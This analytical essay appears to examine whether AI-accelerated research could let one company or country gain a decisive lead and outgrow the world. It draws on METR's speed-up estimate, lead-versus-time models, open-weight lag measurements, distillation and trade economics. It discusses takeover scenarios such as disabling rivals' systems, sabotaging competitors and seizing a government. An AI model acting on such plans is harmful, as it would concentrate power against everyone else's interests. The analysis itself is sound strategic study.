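Stronger evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate from a benchmark index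 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

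Anthropic's figures were close to METR's, although its public wording was more cautious. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

A doubled rate of progress is not enough to show that ε is above 1. The model's test assumes that outside inputs stay fixed, but AI companies have been adding staff and chips. A single improvement, such as the arrival of good coding tools, could also double the rate once without causing further increases. Showing self-sustaining acceleration would require evidence that the rate keeps rising as AI systems improve, by more than the extra staff and chips can explain.

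METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on tests of AI research, AI models generally do better at optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few of the complex debugging problems.

The evidence on judgement is mixed too. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that AI systems doing research were weak both at judging which ideas were worth pursuing and at carrying them out. Human researchers could therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI wrote all the code.

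Better data would help show whether AI research can drive runaway growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and how companies divide up their computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), shares another measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models over time. This loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve science problems, so it could miss gains that matter for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on what companies spend on running AI researchers, which they would need to replace the central guess in their calculation.

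### What acceleration does to a lead

Suppose the feedback does pass the threshold, and that two groups both have it. The simplest case to calculate is one in which a group's growth rate is proportional to its capability, so a group that is twice as capable grows twice as fast. (This is the Jones model with ε equal to 2, which is stronger feedback than in Eth and Davidson's example.) A group's capability after t years is then

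Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its capability at the start and k sets the speed. Growth of this kind is superexponential. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(kY₀), its blow-up point.

If the leader starts at 1.0, the follower starts at 0.9, and k is 0.5, the leader initially grows at a rate of 50% a year and reaches its blow-up point at exactly two years.

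| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.1 |
| 1.98 | 100 | 8.26 | 12 |
| 1.998 | 1,000 | 8.92 | 112 |

As the leader nears the two-year mark, the follower approaches 9 and the ratio between them grows without limit. The leader started only 11% ahead, with no better technology and no secret that the follower lacked.

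Measured in time, the lead never changes. Rearranging the formula, a group reaches any level Y after (1/Y₀ − 1/Y)/k years. Subtracting the leader's time from the follower's gives

(1/0.9 − 1)/k = 0.22 years, or 81 days

whichever level one chooses. The follower reaches 10 after the leader by 81 days, and it reaches 1,000 after the leader by 81 days. It is useful to have separate names for these two measures. The leader's **idea lead** is how much more capability it has than the follower, and its **clock-time lead** is how long the follower will take to reach the point where the leader is now.

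If both groups follow the same rule and each group's progress depends only on its own capability, the leader's clock-time lead stays fixed for any value of ε, because the follower repeats the leader's path later. The value of ε determines how large a capability gap that delay produces. If ε is 1, the leader stays 11% ahead forever, but if ε is 0.5, the follower has reached 99 by the time the leader reaches 100.

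Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect any small lead to become insurmountable once AI does the research. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The calculation supports part of the claim, because above the threshold a small lead really can become a huge difference in capability. It could even be enough to overtake the world. If a company with 0.05% of world output followed the leader's path, and its output kept pace with its capability, it would make the 2,000-fold gain it needs to match everyone else when the follower had grown only tenfold. (Output would probably lag far behind, since factories and robots take time to build.)

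But "insurmountable" doesn't follow from the growing ratio, for several reasons.

**The follower may have more resources.** If extra chips raise the follower's k by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6, and it still starts at 0.9, it catches up after about 13 months, when both groups are at 2.25. It then reaches its blow-up point nearly two months before the leader. The starting lead matters only in combination with k, so a 20% advantage in research speed outweighs a 10% lead in capability.

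**Growth may reach a ceiling.** Suppose physical limits stop both groups at a capability of 100. The leader gets there after 1.98 years, and the follower arrives 81 days later. The leader is more than ten times as capable as the follower for only about 17 days. If the ceiling is 1,000, this period lasts about 83 days. Once the follower reaches the ceiling, the groups are equal, unless the leader has used the time to change something.

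**Faster feedback shortens the delay.** The leader's clock-time lead is 0.11/k years, so it shrinks as k rises. If the leader reached its blow-up point in two months instead of two years, the follower would be only about a week behind. A very fast explosion gives the leader a larger advantage at any moment but less time to use it.

For its lead to be insurmountable, the leader must therefore act within the delay to stop the follower from repeating its path, for example by taking the follower's chips or disabling its systems. Grace's exception for an AI that outgrows the world in a few days is one such case. Anyone who believes a small lead would be decisive should be able to name the action and explain why it would take less time than the delay.

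The calculation also leaves out that the follower might learn from the leader, which would shorten the delay.

### Mistaking a faster field for a growing lead

The main mistake with this test is to treat evidence that the whole field is speeding up as evidence that one group is pulling away. The two are easy to confuse because the same news often seems to support both. For example, a company's announcement that AI writes most of its code doesn't by itself show that the company is pulling away from its rivals, because their AI systems are writing code too.

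Suppose two companies each double their capability every six months, and one is six months ahead, so it is twice as capable. Both then get new AI tools that cut their doubling time to three months. Each would grow faster, but the leader would still be twice as capable as its rival, and its lead in time would have fallen from six months to three.

METR's finding can be misread this way because it compares Anthropic with its own past. It is reasonable evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but the growth gap also depends on what happened everywhere else. If Anthropic's growth rate had doubled from 70% to 140% a year, compounded continuously, while everyone else stayed at 70%, the gap would be 70 points, and a company with 0.05% of the total would need about 11 years to overtake the rest. If everyone else had sped up by the same amount, the gap would be zero and the company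 would never overtake the rest.

A claim probably rests on this mistake if its evidence is about "AI progress" or "the industry", if it pools models from several companies, or if the speed-up comes from a tool that anyone can buy. The claim is stronger if the company uses much better AI researchers internally than its rivals have, and that gap is growing. One can check this by comparing the dates on which the leader and its nearest rival reached a given level of performance, then doing the same for a higher level. If the rival was four months behind at the first level and eight months behind at the second, the leader is pulling away. If the rival was four months behind at both, the leader's head start isn't growing, however fast it is improving.

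## How long rivals would take to catch up

Bostrom proposed judging whether one project could go through a takeoff alone by comparing the length of the takeoff with the project's lead, in calendar time, over its nearest rival. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If the takeoff is much longer than the lead, several projects go through it at the same time.

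Leads in earlier technology races varied widely. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite less than four months before the United States launched its own, while the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. A four-month lead would be decisive in a takeoff that took a few weeks, but would hardly matter in one that took decades. Bostrom thought the leader might or might not gain a decisive advantage in a takeoff that took months or years.

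Suppose a company has 0.05% of world output and a three-month lead. To match everyone else's combined output before a rival reached the company's starting point, it would have to double in size relative to the rest of the world about every eight days. The United States, with a quarter of world output and the same lead, would have to double about every eight weeks.

The test can mislead when progress accelerates, because most of the gains come near the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The second half of the progress takes only about three months. On Gan's equations, a rival following the same path six months behind would overlap with the leader for a year but be only 29% of the way when the leader finished. It is therefore worth comparing the lead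 with the fastest part of the takeoff as well as the whole.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even in a gradual takeoff, which he pictured as the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered them all. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was stronger than the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 90% of the time.

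If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it takes 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are already fairly common in technology, so the leader would only have to keep one to stay 30 years of progress ahead. Kokotajlo expected that it could, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that would not speed up nearly as much as research. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind had never made a profit when Kokotajlo wrote, and its parent company kept funding it.

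He sketched a case in which the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. For that to hold, progress would have to be 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then. If it were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so the lead would pass his 30-year mark only near the top of that range.

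*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the larger mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A leader with 100 more ideas than its rival is one year ahead if the rival gains 100 ideas a year. If the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same lead in ideas puts the leader about five weeks ahead.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if one entered the ramp three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead at the top. Two groups likewise stay a fixed time apart when each relies only on its own progress. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot, because the second car speeds up at the same moment as the first.

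If public discoveries make everyone ten times faster at once, the lead needed to conquer the world may fall from 30 years to three, but an existing three-year lead also shrinks to less than four months, so the leader is no closer to having the lead it needs. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

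The result therefore depends largely on how much of its progress the leader makes in-house. Suppose the leader starts 100 ideas ahead, a year's lead at the old pace, and then begins to gain 1,000 ideas a year. The follower discovers nothing itself but can use all the leader's public discoveries.

| Share of the leader's new ideas made and kept in-house | Ideas the follower gains in a year | Lead after a year, in ideas | Lead after a year, in time |
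|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 200 | 81 days |
| 30% | 700 | 400 | 7 months |
| 50% | 500 | 600 | 14 months |
| 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 years |

If the leader makes 10% of its new ideas in-house, its lead drops from a year to about six weeks as soon as the field speeds up, and recovers to only 81 days a year later. To be a full year ahead again by then, it would have to make about 45% in-house. These figures overstate the lead because a real follower also makes discoveries. If the follower in the last row made 400 discoveries a year of its own, the lead after a year would be 14 months instead of ten years.

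Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a fast-moving world and that such leads were common, but he had changed his mind about how easily a project could keep one. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. In the table, a company with a 30% share has a lead of seven months after one year and twelve months after two, so his claim is plausible if progress is fast enough and rivals discover little themselves.

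A reader asked whether the power to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If the power does depend on ideas, a shrinking lead in time is less reassuring, because the leader may be far more capable even when its rival is only weeks behind.

People still make the mistake of multiplying a lead by the speed of progress, as in "six months ahead at 100 times the speed is like 50 years ahead". The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the lead is still six months after everything has sped up. The claim needs an explanation of what made the leader faster and why its rivals did not get the same thing. Faster progress shortens a lead only if the rivals speed up at about the same time as the leader, so it is also a mistake to assume that it always does.

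### The cost of secrecy

A leader could try to raise its in-house share by publishing and selling less. Grace argued in 2009 that this would slow its own growth, because people improve the tools they use, and a hidden tool has fewer users. Her example was writing. An inventor who kept writing secret would record far less than a person who shared a writing system with others, even though someone who foresaw the invention might expect the inventor to gain a superhuman memory, collect all the world's knowledge and take over. If nobody shared anything, each person would start with less knowledge than a cave dweller and end up with about as much as one.

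Grace concluded that a group hiding its innovations would probably grow more slowly than the rest of the economy combined. The group could still read everyone else's published work, but it would lose the improvements that come from wider use of its innovations, especially its software.

Her argument is weaker for a company that can run a million copies of its AI. The copies could use a secret tool and report its faults to one another, much as a whole society could use writing without sharing it with outsiders. But copies of one system tend to miss the same problems, so in some ways they would be poor substitutes for outside customers. The company could also keep its best system for research and sell the previous one, which would bring in money and feedback while giving away less.

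Even when secrecy slows the leader, it may slow rivals more. Hiding an advance therefore makes sense mainly when rivals have no substitute for it. Suppose a company grows by 60% a year if it releases a tool and 40% if it hides it, while its rivals grow by 55% with the tool and 30% without it. Hiding the tool cuts the company's growth by a third but widens its lead in growth rate from 5 percentage points to 10. If rivals have good tools of their own and would grow by 50% either way, hiding the tool turns the company's 10-point advantage into a 10-point disadvantage.

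Secrecy can also fail. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company could keep secrets better than a country could, because an entire economy has many more places to leak from and the company would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

### Whether copying keeps pace

Kokotajlo and Davidson have since debated how easily rivals could copy new technology once AI systems do the research. Kokotajlo thought people would still leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If research in one country ran 100 times faster than before, its rivals would still take about as long as they do now to dissect and reproduce a new product, which would be obsolete by then. He also thought fewer people would know the secrets, since an organisation staffed by AI systems has no employees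 for a foreign government to recruit, and he expected the more advanced side to get much better at resisting cyberattacks.

Davidson agreed that spying would decline but thought it accounted for only a small part of diffusion, because companies reveal far more by selling products and publishing results. He also questioned whether AI would speed up invention more than imitation. A team copying something starts with extra clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration of what is possible, so AI ought to help it at least as much as it helps the inventor.

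It turned out that Davidson had assumed both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed only the leader did. Kokotajlo accepted that if countries such as Germany, France and Brazil had AI workforces as capable as the leader's, copying might speed up almost as much as research.

Suppose engineers need a year to copy a product without AI, and AI makes the leader's research 100 times faster. By the time the engineers finish, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in a century without AI. If the engineers have weaker AI that makes copying ten times faster, the leader makes ten years' worth of progress before they finish. If their AI is as good as the leader's, the leader makes one year's worth.

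The argument therefore depended on how good the follower's AI would be. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more intelligently. He conceded that a country using AI six months out of date might then copy too slowly to catch up. But he expected the software explosion to reach a limit eventually, after which the follower would get AI almost as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took several more years, the follower would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the industrial growth to overlap with the software explosion and to be well advanced by the time the follower's AI had nearly caught up.

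Competition within the leading country could also help foreign rivals catch up. If two American companies have equally good systems, each has a reason to sell access to foreign manufacturers, who can use it to copy American technology. A company with no close competitor could refuse to let its AI help anyone copy its inventions. Davidson thought a single project that kept its monopoly would have a much better chance of outgrowing the world than a country full of competing firms.

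### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan estimates how long catching up would take, using a model with two countries. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of its capability gap with the leader each month. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because the follower has a lot to learn, and slows as the gap closes.

If the leader stops, the time the follower needs to draw level is

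T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the progress the follower makes each month by its own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Take a gap of 100 units, with diffusion closing 10% of it a month and the follower's own research adding 2.5 units a month. The follower begins by gaining 12.5 units a month, so if it had been keeping pace with the leader, it was eight months behind. But once the gap is down to 50 units, it gains only 7.5 a month, and near the end it gains little more than 2.5. It needs 16 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Without any diffusion, it would need 40.

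Gan assumes that a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In Gan's model, they imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. In the simpler constant-speed version of the model, diffusion's share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight.

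A follower that relies on its own research threatens the leader more than one equally far behind that mostly copies. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, has the same computing power and learns nothing from the leader catches up in 4.4 months if the leader halts. It takes less than six months because computing power keeps growing, so the follower covers the same ground with more chips than the leader had. A follower that mostly copies slows down as it gets close, and copying alone can never take it past the leader.

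In this model, faster research also widens the gap only if copying speeds up by less, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying would keep up. Suppose the leader in the example above keeps moving at 12.5 units a month, with a steady gap of 100 units, or eight months. Now make both sides' research ten times faster. If diffusion still closes only 10% of the gap each month, as Kokotajlo would expect when people do the copying, the gap grows towards 1,000 units and the lag ends up at eight months again. If diffusion also becomes ten times faster, as Davidson would expect when both sides have good AI, the gap stays at 100 units and the lag falls to 24 days.

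### Closed and exchanging laboratories

Grace's point about secrecy also appears in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which models several laboratories that can learn from one another. Burtsev compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research has become, using a reproduction number similar to the one for an epidemic. Improvements lead to ever larger improvements when this number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1.

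Laboratories that exchange ideas can keep accelerating even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two identical laboratories leads to 0.7 units there in the next round and 0.4 units at the other. If both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round, 1.21 in the round after that, and so on. If they stopped exchanging ideas, each round's gain would be only 0.7 times the previous one, and the feedback would die out.

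Burtsev simulated three arrangements and recorded when the first laboratory or bloc passed two thresholds, which stand for human-level AI and superintelligence.

| Arrangement | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Exchanging laboratories | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Competing international blocs | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

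In Burtsev's model, the laboratories that exchanged with each other reached superintelligence almost four years before the closed ones, even though he gave them 20% less research effort and a longer delay before improvements fed back into research. Their lead must therefore come from the exchange. But Burtsev assumed the strength of the exchange and the other settings, so the dates are not forecasts.

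The comparison is also between separate worlds, so it doesn't cover a closed laboratory competing in the same world with laboratories that exchange ideas, where it could read what they published and share nothing back. The model does support the idea that secretive laboratories may make slower progress overall, and that a group that cut itself off from everyone else's ideas could lose the feedback it was counting on.

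### How far behind rivals are now

Many measurements of the lag compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to match Kimi's score on an index of general ability was Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days before 3 December. By the same measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

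The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. A fair comparison of two periods should use either the lag at release or an average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

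The lag also depends on the test. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test using photographs of furniture assembly.

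*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make a follower look closer than it is. Private tests are therefore better evidence, though they cover only some of the abilities that matter.

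Rivals could stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. Kokotajlo would expect this if copying did not speed up along with research.

The leader's nearest rival is not always an open-weight developer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score of 53. Kimi scored 55, and only Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored higher, at 58. No company had much of a lead on that measure, while Raschka's index soon afterwards put the best open-weight model two months behind. Anyone who claims that a company is far ahead should name its nearest competitor of any kind and show that the lead holds up on more than one index.

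Matching a leader's model is also easier than matching its total capability, which depends on how many copies of the model it can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a Chinese company matched an American company's model but had a seventh as many chips, it could do only about a seventh as much work. Chinese developers are only months behind despite having much less hardware, which suggests that they learn a lot from the leaders, use their chips more efficiently, or both.

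### Distillation and parallel discovery

Rivals can learn from a leader through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. According to the advisory, the six Chinese companies had sent millions of requests to these models since at least late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text). They allegedly used intermediaries to get round geographic restrictions and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and concluded that it greatly shortened development.

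If they are right, American developers could lengthen their lead considerably by blocking it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) disagrees, pointing out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was a clear improvement even though American companies had strengthened their defences before its release. Moonshot has attributed the performance of its previous model, Kimi K3, to new model and training designs.

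One release is limited evidence against the agencies' account, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or found ways round the new defences. But it suggests that distillation is not the only thing keeping Chinese developers close. A better test would be whether the lag keeps growing over several releases while the defences hold.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company can stop it by keeping its best model to itself. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete, working cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues wrote this for Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its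 competitors, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 very capable in its tests. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 for each version of the browser. Restricting access gave defenders several months to prepare, but it did not give Anthropic a permanent monopoly on the ability to build such attacks.

Rivals can also catch up by making the same advance themselves rather than copying it. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The results were so close together that the companies had little time to copy each other, though both may have built on the same published research.

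Keeping a discovery secret helps the leader much less if a rival is likely to make the same discovery within weeks. In Kokotajlo's terms, the leader keeps the idea in-house, but its lead over that rival hardly grows. But one shared milestone is a small sample, and two systems can reach the same score by different methods. The milestone also doesn't show whether rivals make the same discoveries about how to train AI, which they have more reason to keep secret.

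### What public gaps miss

All these measurements depend on when companies release their models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true lead is the gap between public releases, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower kept its own private.

Willison reports that Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 four months before Fable's release, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for only those 12 days. Anthropic's true lead would then be about 172 days, or nearly six months, compared with the public gap of 64 days. If Moonshot had also kept its model private for four months, the true lead would be 64 days.

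Public scores could become a worse measure of the lead just when it matters most. A company that wanted to outgrow its rivals would have good reason to stop releasing its best systems. A rival that matched the leader's last public model would then seem to have caught up, even while falling further behind. Any argument from public scores that nobody is far ahead therefore depends on whether the leading companies still release their best models, and how long they wait before doing so.

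## What the group would need from the rest of the world

A company that kept its AI a year ahead of every rival's would still need other people's property to turn that lead into output. An AI system can design a robot, but building it takes metal, motors, chips, electricity, a factory and, for now, people to work there. Other companies and countries own almost all of the physical inputs. If the company buys them, it has to share the gains with the sellers. If it tries to make everything itself, it produces less at first.

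Davidson worked through this problem in his 2025 article for Forethought, first for a country and then for a single company.

### Why accelerating growth favours large economies

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because an economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. If every country followed the same accelerating path by itself, the largest would pull away, just as the leading AI developer did in the earlier calculation.

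The American economy is about 50% larger than China's. At 3% growth, China would need 14 years to reach the American economy's current size. If both economies later sped up until they doubled every two years, and China remained 14 years behind on the same path, the American economy would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times larger. Davidson uses the same proportions to argue that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could pull this far ahead.

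### Trade and the one-half condition

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they can grow like a single economy with the remaining 75%. When an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, those countries together start out growing three times as fast as the United States, and the American share shrinks towards zero. Davidson concludes that a country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they could outgrow the rest of the world.

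The one-half condition assumes that the rest of the world trades as one economy and has equally good technology. If no country traded with any other, the United States would only need to be the largest economy. Better technology also lowers the threshold. If AI makes a group with share s grow k times as fast as an economy of the same size without it, the group can outgrow everyone else when k is larger than (1 − s)/s. The United States would need an advantage of more than threefold and China about fivefold, while a company with 0.25% of the world's physical capital would need about 400-fold. The advantage has to last, because the threshold returns to one half once rivals have copied the technology.

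### Getting the United States past half

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output because of its lead in AI. He suggests that a gain as large as Britain's between 1700 and 1870 would raise its share to 70%, but such a gain would raise it only to about 53%.

If American companies sell their AI services to factories abroad, as he expects, output will rise there too. The American share will then grow only if those companies collect a large part of those gains.

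Suppose the United States produces 25 units and everyone else produces 75, and AI doubles output everywhere. The United States now produces 50 of 200 units, which is still 25%. If American companies collect half of the 75 extra units produced abroad, American income rises to 87.5 units, or 44% of the total. For American income to reach half of the total, they would have to collect two-thirds of those extra units. That fraction falls as AI raises output further, but it stays high for a company that starts with almost no output.

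| Rise in world output | Fraction of others' gains the United States must collect to reach half | Fraction a company with 0.05% must collect |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 67% | almost 100% |
| 3-fold | 50% | 75% |
| 10-fold | 37% | 56% |

ESRogs argued that an even split of the gains from trade would keep any group below half. That is true of the company in this table, but the United States can exceed half because it also keeps all the growth in its own factories. These are shares of income, though, and most of the production would still happen in other countries, whose governments could tax it.

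### The cost of self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more chips.

Davidson imagines that the United States already has more than half of world output when it cuts off trade, and that output then falls by two-thirds everywhere. The American share is unchanged, so the country is still on course to outgrow the others. Returning to its old output would take 37 years at 3% growth, 19 months if its economy doubled every year, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. Davidson therefore thinks a country might accept the loss for the sake of later dominance.

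His example depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the other countries keep trading among themselves and lose only half. Each side would then produce the same amount, so the United States would no longer have a majority.

The cost could also last longer than Davidson suggests. In the model of British trade discussed on Overcoming Bias, cutting Britain off from foreign markets during the Industrial Revolution would have reduced its productivity growth from 0.4% to 0.22% a year. Britain would have lost income and also improved its technology more slowly. The model is weaker evidence about a country with half of world output, because that country would have a much larger home market.

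Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. American output would never fall, but it would grow more slowly than with full trade while the country learned to make what it used to import.

The group might also avoid most of the cost of stopping trade by threatening to stop and then bargaining. Suppose the United States produces 60 units and everyone else 40, and that a break in trade would leave them with 20 and 13. The other countries would be better off accepting a deal that gave the United States 70 units and left them 30. They would still be outgrown, but they would be richer in the meantime than if trade stopped. With only 25% of world output, the United States could not make this threat credibly, since its share would shrink if it stopped trading. Bargaining can therefore help a country that already produces more than half of world output, but it doesn't explain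 how a country reaches that share.

The bargain also requires each side to act as a unit, but the companies within a country make their own deals. An American company that sells an advanced machine to a German one gets paid for the machine, but nobody pays the United States for what German industry learns from it. Every such sale makes both companies richer and reduces the future American share. The American government would have to block these sales or charge enough to cover the wider benefit, against the wishes of its companies. Davidson finds this most plausible if a small group had seized control of the government, or if a bloc of allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

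### One company against $400 trillion

In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI computing power. It could afford this because investors prefer it or because its better software earns more from each chip. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. Since AI would by then do far more mental work than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

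The company would still own very little of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The machines would have to build more machines quickly enough to double the company's stock every month. After nine doublings, the stock would be worth $512 trillion.

Both starting assumptions are generous. According to Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, it took the combined spending of the big technology companies to reach that amount, and most of what they bought cannot make more machinery. Davidson's $400 trillion is four times a world output of $100 trillion. With 2026's output of $128 trillion, the same ratio gives $512 trillion, which nine doublings would only just reach. In the ninth month alone, the company would have to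 add $256 trillion of capital, or two years of current world output.

When Davidson wrote the article, he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after human-level AI. The table uses his starting figure of $1 trillion and compares that rate with faster ones. It also shows the results if the company keeps its monopoly for two years.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Capital after two years | Time to reach $400 trillion |
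|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | Far more than $400 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | $256 trillion | 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | $4 trillion | 8.6 years |

If the company's capital doubles every year, a two-year monopoly leaves it with only 1% of the world's capital. If it doubles every three months, the company reaches 39% in two years and would pass half a couple of months later. Small changes in the assumptions therefore matter a lot in this middle case. For example, if everyone else's capital doubled every year, the company would need almost three years to reach half.

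The target could also be lower than $400 trillion. Much of the world's capital is of little use for making more machines, and its owners would not devote all the rest to growth. If only a tenth of the world's capital went toward growth, the company would have to reach $40 trillion, which would take 16 months at a doubling time of three months.

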